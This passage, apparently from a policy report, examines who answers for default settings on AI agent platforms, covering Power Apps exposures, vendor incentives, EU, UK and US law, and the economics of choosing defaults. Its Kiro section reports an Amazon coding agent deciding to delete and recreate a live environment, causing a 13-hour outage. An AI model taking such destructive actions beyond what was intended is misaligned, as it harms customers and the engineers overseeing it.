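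How much checking we can fairly expect of a builder depends on what the agent handles. Before sharing an agent that may have access to medical files, a builder should at least test it with a question it shouldn't be able to answer. Microsoft might not be to blame for a label that nobody had misread yet, but it would be if it kept the label after learning that many people had misread it.

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an administrator can also take the choice away from the builder by requiring or blocking the use of builders' credentials. Suppose an administrator requires them so that overnight agents keep working. The furniture shop's HR manager then has to connect the HR agent through their own account, and an employee uses the agent to find a colleague's medical certificate.

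The vendor's argument fails against the HR manager, who couldn't change the setting, but it works against the administrator, who made a deliberate choice for the organisation after Microsoft had warned about oversharing. The case for holding the vendor responsible is weak because the administrator's choice replaced the default. The HR manager is still responsible for connecting the HR drive and sharing the agent with all staff.

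### Power Apps, 2021

Power Apps is a Microsoft product for building business software with little or no code. It predates AI agents, but administrators manage it from the same console as Copilot Studio. In 2021 its users could build "portals", public websites that displayed lists of records from a database. They could also turn on a data feed that let other programs download a list. A separate switch on a different tab made the list obey access permissions, but it was off by default. If they turned on the feed but not this switch, anyone could download the list without signing in.

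SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the data was open by default, which leaves out the builder's part. The default made it dangerous to turn on the feed, an ordinary action, but these lists were exposed only after a builder did so.

UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) gives the security company's own account. One of its analysts found an open list on 24 May 2021, and on 24 June the company reported the general problem to Microsoft, with examples that included US government records on COVID-19. On 29 June Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was "by design". UpGuard then notified 47 affected organisations itself, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft, about a total of 38 million exposed records. About 253,000 records from the haulage company J.B. Hunt contained what appeared to be US Social Security numbers.

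Records can be exposed without being stolen. Indiana's logs showed that only UpGuard had accessed its data. Maryland's health department told CRN that it had found no sign that personal information had been disclosed (*Microsoft Makes Power Apps Changes Following ‘Sensitive Data’ Exposure*).

Microsoft told CRN that only a small subset of customers had set up portals this way and that its main design tool had strong privacy settings by default. That may be true, but neither company published a more useful figure, the share of builders with private data who turned on the feed and left it open.

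The vendor's argument seems strong, because Microsoft had described the behaviour accurately and published a warning, and builders knew what their lists contained and could fix the problem with one switch. Greg Pollock of UpGuard guessed that many of the people responsible were not experts and had not read the documentation. But several government bodies had missed the problem in security reviews, and Microsoft's own staff had left a list of 332,000 payroll contacts open.

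The design helps explain why careful people missed it. Permissions on the database tables blocked anonymous visitors by default, but lists ignored those permissions, including any custom ones, until the builder turned on the separate switch. A builder who had set permissions on a table had good reason to think the data was safe.

UpGuard could see over a thousand open lists across a few hundred portals, while each customer could see only its own. Customers had to ask Microsoft for the logs to find out who had downloaded their data. UpGuard accepted that the software was working "by design", meaning it had not malfunctioned, but that did not justify the design. Microsoft's decision to close the case is harder to excuse than the original default, because by then it knew about the pattern.

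Microsoft later released a tool for finding open lists and turned permissions on by default for new portals. Starting with a later release, new sites enforced permissions regardless of the builder's setting, and data feeds on existing sites stopped working unless they had suitable permissions. In October 2022, Microsoft also made new sites private by default and stopped offering data feeds on them.

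Data continued to leak from the product, since renamed Power Pages, but now because organisations gave anonymous visitors excessive permissions, as Costello (2024) describes in *Microsoft Power Pages*. One provider of services to Britain's NHS exposed more than 1.1 million records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration Leads to Data Exposure*. These organisations granted the access themselves, so they bear more of the blame than the builders who left a default setting unchanged in 2021.

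### Kiro and the Amazon outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. Citing four people familiar with the matter, it said engineers had let the agent Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

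Amazon attributed the disruption to user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said no customer had contacted it about the disruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but AWS told GeekWire that this had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

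"Any action" overstates how much needs approval under Kiro's default, at least as AWS documented it in August 2026. In the default mode, called Autopilot, the agent changes most files immediately and the user can review the changes afterwards. AWS's pages aren't entirely consistent about shell commands. One says they need approval, while *Autopilot* says the mode runs them without approval at each step. Neither page shows what the engineer's settings were in December.

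If deleting the environment took a shell command and the August defaults already applied, either the engineer approved the command or someone had already allowed it to run without a prompt. The published accounts don't show which happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the second explanation slightly better. In either case, the approval default didn't cause the outage, although it may have failed to prevent it.

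The permissions Kiro started with probably mattered more than its approval setting. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon also cited permissions in its explanation. Afterwards it required peer review for access to live systems, a change to how its staff worked rather than to Kiro's approval setting.

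Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But using an agent may have made the outage more likely, since an engineer working by hand might have hesitated to delete the environment.

Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions, so calling the outage "user error" moved the blame from one part of Amazon to another. Amazon still had to explain the outage to its customers. If an outside company had suffered the same failure, calling it user error would have shifted responsibility from AWS to that company.

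### What vendors gain from a setting

Settings can affect how much a vendor earns. OpenAI charges credits when workspace agents run, and an agent uses more credits if it runs on a schedule, works in a busy Slack channel or processes large files. A wide retrieval scope can increase this paid work, and requiring approval can delay it. As of April 2026, administrators could limit spending for a workspace or a role but not for a single agent.

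Vendors also want people to keep using their products. Amazon set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company sells Kiro by subscription. Frequent prompts could make it harder to meet that target and to sell subscriptions.

These interests don't determine every default. OpenAI's workspace agents ask before write actions even though asking slows them down, perhaps because OpenAI could lose a large customer over a damaging mistake. Bargaining power may matter too. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data, but consumers have had to opt out.

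A vendor's gain from a default is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, particularly when the default departs from the vendor's own advice in a way that could increase usage, as Microsoft's setting for workflow approvals does. Anthropic reduced a similar conflict of interest when it stopped charging subscribers for the text its classifier processes, though it still benefits when agents work longer.

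### Whether vendors can know how customers use a setting

Vendors can reply that they don't know what each customer is building. A vaccination website, for example, should publish the addresses of its clinics but keep patients' names private. Microsoft couldn't tell just from a builder turning on a feed whether it contained addresses or names, and no single default would have suited both.

This is a good reason not to blame a vendor merely because a default was wrong for one customer, but it is a weaker excuse when a default fails many customers in the same way. UpGuard found four portals whose medical appointment lists had the same technical name, which suggests that the format came from Microsoft's own catalogue. If so, Microsoft knew that customers would use the product for medical appointments, even though it didn't know what any particular clinic was doing.

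### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to find anyone who is individually to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials, and Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing.

In March 2026, after four serious incidents in a week on its retail website, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also cites press reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider pattern until someone deleted the reference.

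Even by Amazon's account, the engineer was one of several people who contributed to the failure. Somebody had let the wiki go out of date, somebody had made it available to the agent, and the agent's designers had not built it to catch the problem. Amazon separately acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Each person could truthfully say that somebody else might have prevented the failure.

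Adding people can even make a check weaker. Suppose a vendor, an administrator, a builder and an end user would each notice a bad setting 80 per cent of the time if they looked. If all four always look, independently of one another, together they miss only 0.16 per cent of bad settings (0.2⁴). But if each looks only a quarter of the time because the others are there, each notices 20 per cent of bad settings, and together they miss 41 per cent (0.8⁴), compared with 20 per cent for one person who always looks.

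Organisations can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who checks what. OpenAI advises administrators to set rules for review, approval, rollback and incident response before they widely release agents that can write to outside systems. Its logs record changes to each agent, so an organisation can find out who altered a setting. But someone still needs to be given the job of checking defaults that nobody has altered.

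### Dividing the responsibility

Both arguments assume that people should answer for what they could reasonably know and change. By that standard, each party involved bears a different share of the responsibility.

| Party | What it is best placed to know or change | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor | The default, its label and failures across customers | Defaults and labels that predictably mislead people, and delay in fixing them |
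| Administrator | The organisation's limits | The limits it sets or removes, and their side effects |
| Builder | The agent's purpose, data and audience | The choices they make, and unsuitable settings they had a fair chance to notice |
| End user | The particular request | What they ask for, and actions they approve after seeing a clear prompt |

These duties overlap, and one party's failure doesn't excuse the other's. In the Power Apps case, builders should have tested whether a stranger could open their lists, and Microsoft should have acted when UpGuard reported the pattern. A vendor's responsibility also grows as it learns more, so a default that was an honest mistake at launch can become negligent later.

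Dividing the cost is harder. A vendor could pay in proportion to the share of the harm its default causes. On the imaginary platform, the default causes 272 of 8,000 cases, so the vendor would pay 3.4 per cent of each loss, or $13.60 of the shop's $400. If reviewers caught every mistake, the default would cause 2,000 cases and the vendor would pay 25 per cent, or $100.

This means the vendor pays less when its approval prompts are so poor that they would have stopped few mistakes. A vendor shouldn't benefit from designing bad prompts, so its share should be based on the prompts it could reasonably have built. That requires evidence of how well better prompts perform, and the vendor holds most of it.

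## What the law requires of vendors, builders and organisations

Even if Microsoft ought to pay part of the shop's $400, a court in December 2026 probably wouldn't order it to. Most laws that deal with default settings bind the organisation that uses the software, or protect only consumers and children. The EU's main rules on human oversight of AI bind vendors more directly, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and won't cover most agents.

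### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they store it and who can access it.

This duty falls on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. Suppose the furniture shop is in Ireland and builds its human-resources agent in Microsoft's Agent Builder. The shop decides that the agent will answer questions about leave, so it is the controller. Microsoft searches the files for the shop, so for that task it is normally the processor.

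If the builder leaves the list of SharePoint folders blank, the agent can also search the rota of colleagues' absences. Nobody needs the rota to answer a question about leave entitlement, so the shop has probably broken Article 25(2) of the GDPR. Microsoft decided that a blank list lets the agent search everything, but that article doesn't bind Microsoft because it is a processor.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains the duty in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The duty applies to every controller, whatever its size. Under the guidelines, controllers who use off-the-shelf software should assess it and switch off functions that don't fit their purpose, so a shop can't defend a setting by pointing out that it was the software's default.

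Microsoft still has some duties as a processor. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep data secure, and Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. A vendor that uses data for its own purposes, such as training a model on consumers' chats, becomes the controller for that use, and Article 25(2) then applies to it directly.

Breaking the rule can be costly for a company that both chooses a default and runs the service. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly for an interface that nudged users towards less private settings (Mirza, Giardini and Buza, 2025, *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features?*). The authority also found that TikTok had broken Article 25(2) by making children's accounts public by default. On an agent platform, the company that answers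 for a default is usually different from the one that chose it.

Bygrave predicted in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that Article 25 of the GDPR would have little effect on how companies build information systems, partly because it gave them too little incentive to build privacy in. That seems to be true of agent platforms, although customers who fear a fine may still press a vendor for narrower defaults.

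Under EU law, leaving a default unchanged also doesn't count as consent. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies. This rule protects the colleague whose absences are in the rota, but it doesn't help a builder who never opened the settings page, because the builder isn't being asked to consent to the use of their own data.

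### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act covers agents under its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, not as a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* For example, since 2 August 2026, people who deal with an agent have generally had a right to know that it is an AI system. The Commission says its thinking on agents is still preliminary.

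The Act's rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on Annex III's list of sensitive uses. The list includes recruiting staff, deciding promotions and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

An agent that only answers questions about the leave policy is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, but one that compares two candidates for promotion probably is. The shop's refund agent isn't on the list, even if it could send large sums to the wrong person. Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from the rules if they pose no significant risk, but the provider has to document why.

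According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. A vendor therefore couldn't take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk category by setting it to "always ask" for approval.

How a vendor describes its platform may matter more. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers products marketed as suitable for almost anything. If the maker doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promoted them. A vendor that banned recruitment in its terms but offered a template for ranking job applicants would have a weak case for saying it had excluded that use. The guidelines won't be binding even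 in their final form, though, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

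Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act doesn't specify whether a new default counts as a significant change. If it does, a vendor might put off correcting a careless default on an old product to avoid bringing the whole product under the rules.

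### Who has to provide oversight

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces), override its output and stop it.

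The Act lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It therefore doesn't clearly require approval prompts to be on by default. A provider could leave them off and tell deployers to turn them on, as long as that was enough for effective oversight.

Microsoft did something close to this with its workflow tools, but today a builder can ignore its advice to turn approvals on. Under *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions included the same advice, an organisation that left the default at "No" would be breaking the law, while the vendor that chose the default might not be.

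Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employee who can't refuse an action without falling behind on ten other customers arguably lacks that authority. Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. OpenAI lets eligible customers export records of each agent's runs and its requests to connected apps, which would help meet the logging requirement.

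Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, comes with a fixed approval rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Where the rule applies, nobody in the organisation can turn approval off, so it isn't a default.

### When a builder becomes the provider

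Article 25 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 25 of the GDPR, moves the provider's duties when somebody changes a system's purpose. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from an industry foundation for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. Few duties may apply to the agent until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

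Suppose the furniture shop's HR manager does this by connecting a folder to the leave agent. If the platform wasn't already high-risk, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of the new system. The shop would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies.

The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help. The July amendments specify that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A vendor that had measured how many bad actions get past its approval prompts would arguably have to share the result. Providers that don't cooperate can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

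A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The shop would then breach the vendor's conditions by doing so and have to comply without the vendor's help. But if the vendor's marketing had already made the platform high-risk under the draft guidelines, the shop wouldn't have changed its purpose, and the vendor would still be the provider. Who has to design the oversight may therefore depend on what the vendor promised on its sales pages.

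### Whether an unsafe default is a defective product

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators to enforce it. A person who suffers harm may have a more direct route to compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive expressly covers software, including cloud software.

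The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agent platforms change so often that many could be covered fairly soon.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy their personal online storage, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photos because it acts without approval by default. The user could argue that no one expects software to do that without asking, and that the vendor knew most people would leave the setting alone. The vendor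 could reply that its instructions explained the risk and that the user could have turned on approvals with one click. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive.

The claimant would also have to show that the defect caused the loss. If the only defect was the missing prompt, the vendor could argue that a prompt probably wouldn't have saved the photos, since Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands. The claimant might do better to argue that a safe design would have included a recycle bin, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

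Several of the directive's rules favour claimants. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. A builder's carelessness doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person, though the vendor may be able to recover some of it from the builder. The vendor can't exclude its liability by contract, and it can remain liable for a defect it introduces in a later update. A vendor that switched an existing product from asking for approval to acting without it couldn't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold.

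But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It excludes property used only for work. It doesn't compensate anyone for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, so it wouldn't cover the $400 refund or the leaked medical certificate. Only individuals can claim, so the shop couldn't use it against Microsoft. Directive 2024/2853 (2024) leaves people free to bring other claims under national law, such as for breach of contract.

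Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. In June 2026, Jones Day listed several countries that still had only draft bills, including Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found uneven progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company and would have to use the existing national law, which may not treat software as a product.

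### The United Kingdom

The UK kept data protection by default when it left the EU, and Article 25 of the UK GDPR, *Data protection by design and by default*, also binds the controller. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

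The UK's children's code is much more specific about defaults. It requires settings to be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests. The code has applied in full since September 2021 and covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, including services not designed for children. It could cover a chatbot that teenagers use for homework, but it normally wouldn't cover a platform for building workplace agents.

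The code binds the company that runs the service, so unlike Article 25(2), it often applies to whoever picks the default. Mirza and colleagues note that California and Maryland have passed similar codes, though an industry group has challenged both in court.

Within the UK, the new product liability rules will apply only in Northern Ireland, which has to implement them by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

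### Consumer protection in the United States

The US has no general federal law on default settings, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. People can't reasonably avoid harm from a default they don't know about, so this test partly depends on whether keeping the default was a choice.

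In 2011 the FTC used it against FrostWire, which made a file-sharing app for Android phones. By default, the app made photos, videos and other files already on the phone available to strangers. Users could change the settings, but the FTC argued that many would share private files without realising it. FrostWire settled and agreed to stop using such defaults.

The FTC made a similar argument in 2022 against Epic Games, whose video game *Fortnite* had voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers. According to the FTC, Epic's employees had urged the company to change the default, and strangers had bullied and harassed children through the chat. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default and paid $275 million over related breaches of children's privacy law.

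These cases deal with defaults more directly than anything in the AI Act, and they targeted the company that chose the setting. The FTC's account of Epic resembles the Power Apps case, in which Microsoft learned of a problem and at first left the default unchanged. But both US cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the defaults were unlawful. The FTC acts after the harm has started, and it chooses which cases to bring. It has sometimes protected small businesses as well as individuals, so a shop might benefit, but a large organisation would probably have to rely on its contract.

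Mirza and colleagues cite South Korean and Indian bans on adding paid extras by default, and EU law entitles consumers to a refund if a trader charges them for an extra they did not deselect. These rules have a similar limit, because none of them clearly covers the usage-based billing that Microsoft turns on by default for business customers.

### An airline's chatbot and the vendors' contracts

When an agent harms a customer, the organisation using it is the obvious one to sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused him the discount because its policy, on a web page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow this.

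A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Vendors expect similar checking when they say that the documentation explained a setting, although courts may expect more of it from a business that builds an agent than from a grieving passenger.

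The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned what a chatbot said rather than something an agent did, and the software supplier wasn't a party to the case. If the furniture shop had to compensate a customer in the same way, it could try to recover the money from its vendor, but its contract would probably limit how much it could recover.

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Microsoft used in 2025 left most of this risk with the customer:

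| | OpenAI's business terms | Microsoft's customer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most the customer can usually recover | What it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months | What it paid for the product concerned in the previous 12 months |
| Copyright claims over the model's output | OpenAI defends the customer, unless it disabled or ignored safety features | Microsoft defends the customer, if it kept the required safeguards on |
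| Wrong actions by an agent | No equivalent promise | No equivalent promise |

OpenAI's terms also made customers responsible for deciding whether output suited their purposes, including through human review where appropriate. Large customers can negotiate different terms, but a small shop usually can't.

Suppose the shop pays $30 a month for each of the 12 people on its support team, or $4,320 a year. If the agent makes a mistake that costs $50,000, the shop could recover at most $4,320 from the vendor, even if it proved that the default caused the mistake. Microsoft's limit can be tighter for an organisation that spends heavily on its other products but little on the agent platform.

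The vendor's copyright promises protect a customer only while the customer keeps the safety settings on. The shop gets no such protection for an agent's actions, whether it keeps the approval default or changes it.

### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it does about defaults | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25(2), EU and UK | The controller, usually the organisation using the agent | Requires it to limit personal data by default | In force |
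| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider of a high-risk system | Requires effective oversight, but no particular approval setting | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Whoever turns a system into a high-risk one | Can make a builder's organisation responsible for the design | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system | Requires it to follow the provider's instructions, including any on settings | Same dates |
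| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software company | May treat an unsafe default as a defect | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, subject to national law |
| UK children's code | Online services that children are likely to use | Requires high-privacy defaults | In force |
| US ban on unfair practices | Most companies | Lets the FTC challenge a harmful default | In force, case by case |
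| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The organisation whose chatbot gave wrong information | Doesn't deal with defaults | Decided in 2024, not binding on other courts |
| Vendors' standard contracts | The vendor and its customer | Leave most losses from a default with the customer | 2025 terms |

No rule in the table clearly requires Microsoft to make a refund agent ask before it pays. The GDPR controls what the agent may search but barely addresses whether it should ask before acting. The AI Act's oversight rules, which are not yet in effect, won't apply to refunds. Product liability doesn't cover the lost $400. The FTC could perhaps act if enough small businesses suffered the same harm, but someone would first have to notice the pattern, and the vendor is best placed to do so.

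The largest legal gap therefore concerns ordinary business agents that can lose money or expose information but do not fall into a high-risk category. Vendors of these agents have no clear legal duty to choose a default that matches their own advice, to tell customers how many of them keep the default, or to correct it once they know that builders misread it.

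## How a default should be chosen

The law lets most vendors choose their own defaults, but economists and lawyers have proposed several rules for choosing well. A vendor could pick the setting that a majority of informed customers would pick, the one that the fewest customers change, or the one that does the least harm when it is wrong. It could also pick a setting that makes somebody reveal what they know, set no default, or fit the default to the task or the person. These rules often lead to different settings. Many of the arguments for them come from pensions, where the person who has the setting bears most of its consequences, but on an agent platform that person's customers and colleagues often bear them.

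### What most informed people would pick

A default saves people effort if it gives them what they would have chosen after thinking about it. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues argue that defaults are a good idea when a large majority want the same thing, such as a cheap index fund for their pension. To find out what people want, a vendor could look at the settings of builders who have had plenty of time to change them.

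Those settings may partly reflect the old default, though. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies and noted a few in which a default kept affecting behaviour after researchers removed it. A majority vote also ignores how much each person has at stake. It would let 60 builders who would each save a few minutes outvote 40 who would each risk a serious mistake.

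The rule works for approvals at the extremes. Almost everyone would let an agent read a calendar without a prompt but would want one before it permanently deletes a shared folder. The rule doesn't produce a single default for retrieval scope, because informed builders would agree only that an agent should search what its task needs.

### What the fewest people change

Thaler and Sunstein suggested in 2003 that a good default is the one the fewest people opt out of. A vendor can apply this rule using only its own records, and doing so limits the time people spend changing settings.

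But people are probably quicker to abandon defaults that interrupt them than silent ones, so the rule would tend to favour agents that act without asking and search everything. A vendor could use the rule to choose between two approval settings that builders see equally often, but not to choose a retrieval scope.

### When people put off a change

Carroll and colleagues built a model to work out when a default is better than making people choose. In the model, a worker wants to save a share *s* of their pay but starts at the default rate *d*. They lose κ(*s* − *d*)² each period they stay at the default, where κ is a constant, so being twice as far from the right rate quadruples the loss. Changing the rate takes time, which is easier to spare in some periods than others, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet week, but people with present bias wait too long.

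If *p* is the chance that someone makes the change in any one period, their expected loss is

**average cost of switching + loss per period × (1 − p) ÷ p**

The last part, (1 − p) ÷ p, is the average number of periods they wait. Suppose a poor setting costs one builder $10 a week, and she has a 10 per cent chance of fixing it each week. She waits nine weeks on average and loses $90. Another builder's setting costs him $40 a week, which bothers him enough to give him an 80 per cent chance of fixing it each week. He waits a quarter of a week on average and loses $10. Leaving aside the cost of switching, the builder with the worse setting loses less.

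Carroll and colleagues show that, for people with present bias, the best policy takes one of three forms:

- If people want similar things and don't procrastinate much, the default should be in the middle of what they want.
- If they want very different things but don't procrastinate much, it should be towards one end. The people it suits worst then change it quickly, and the others can wait for a convenient time.
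- If they procrastinate a lot, they should have to choose. With moderate procrastination, this is best only if they also want very different things.

### Two groups of builders

A simpler example shows how the answer changes. Suppose 100 builders use a platform, 60 with calendar agents that should act at once and 40 with refund agents that should ask first. Changing the setting, or choosing one at the start, takes $100 of a builder's time. A refund builder with the wrong setting loses $600 over the agent's life. A calendar builder with the wrong setting loses $80 in one version and $400 in the other.

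The table gives the total cost to the 100 builders. In the rows with procrastination, half of the builders who would gain by switching never switch.

| Calendar builder's loss from the wrong setting | Procrastination | Default: act at once | Default: ask first | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | None | $4,000 | $4,800 | $10,000 |
| $80 | Half never switch | $14,000 | $4,800 | $10,000 |
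| $400 | None | $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| $400 | Half never switch | $14,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

In the second row, for example, 20 refund builders switch away from "act at once" at a cost of $100 each, and the other 20 keep it and lose $600 each, for a total of $14,000. If the default is "ask first", the calendar builders keep it, because switching would cost more than the $80 they lose.

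In every row, most builders want their agents to act at once, but that default produces the smallest total loss only when nobody procrastinates. Active choice produces the smallest loss only in the last row, where the wrong setting does serious harm to both groups and many builders put off changing it. In the first row, "act at once" produces a smaller loss than "ask first", even though it has 40 opt-outs and "ask first" has none.

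### Whether the reluctance to switch is a real cost

The example assumes that the builders who never switch could do so for $100, like everyone else. But they behave as if switching cost them more than the $600 they lose by waiting. Perhaps they are so busy that it really would cost them $700. In that case, making all 100 builders choose would cost 50 × $100 + 50 × $700 = $40,000, and active choice would be by far the worst policy in the last row instead of the best. Active choice beats "act at once" only if the real cost to the slower half is below $180 each.

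In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2022) describe people as acting as if leaving the default had a cost γ, of which only a share π is real. The best policy depends on π, but a vendor's records would look the same whatever its value. Making people choose is the best policy if π is low enough for everyone, and the worst if π is high enough for everyone. In the second case, the default with the fewest opt-outs is best, provided that people's preferences cluster evenly around one value and are unrelated to their switching costs.

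In a 2020 draft, Goldin and Reck applied this to one firm's pension plan. Making employees choose was best if less than 8 per cent of the apparent cost (about $160 for the median employee) was real. Above that share, the best default was the saving rate that earned the full employer contribution.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) compared several explanations for default effects, including procrastination, inattention and the effort of opting out. The best default and the size of the benefit depended on which explanation was assumed. But Goldin and Reck note that, for the firms in that study, the best default was fairly stable across explanations. The larger disagreement arises when requiring people to choose is also an option.

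Evidence on why people keep a default can narrow the range for π but can't settle its exact value. Blumenstock and colleagues found that mental work and present bias both contributed to the default effect in Afghanistan. The mental work is a real burden, but present bias makes people exaggerate it. A builder who never knew the approval menu existed wasn't avoiding any effort, so π is close to zero for that builder. This is a reason to show builders the important settings at least once.

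### Making builders choose

Carroll and colleagues also studied a large US financial company that had used active choice without meaning to. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only about 5 per cent failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system that employees had to call to join.

Three months after being hired, employees who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to be in the plan than those under the telephone system, who took 30 months to reach about the same saving rates. When the company replaced the form with the telephone system, it also changed other features of the plan, mostly in ways that made joining more attractive, so the form's effect may have been larger. But the researchers couldn't separate the effect of having to choose from that of replacing paper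 with a telephone.

A reminder may not have the same effect. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the plan. Over the next four months, 3.3 per cent of those who answered the survey joined, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't answer. A vendor that emails builders about an approval menu should probably not expect many to open the menu.

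Active choice works badly when people don't know enough to choose well. Carroll and colleagues recommend it for deciding how much to save, which workers know something about, but prefer a default for how the money is invested. A similar distinction applies to agent settings. A builder knows what an agent is for, and so roughly which files it needs, which makes active choice suitable for retrieval scope. The platform could ask "Which folders does this agent need?" during set-up, with nothing selected.

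Choosing an approval setting requires knowledge that builders usually lack, such as how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them a reviewer would catch. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own approval rules stopped less overreach than people who approved each action. Vendors should therefore set a default for approvals and ask builders only for facts they know, such as whether an agent will contact customers.

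### What does the least harm when it is wrong

Some builders will have the wrong setting under any default. A cautious vendor could choose the one whose mistakes are cheapest, counting how long each mistake lasts:

**harm of a wrong default = harm per week × weeks until someone fixes it**

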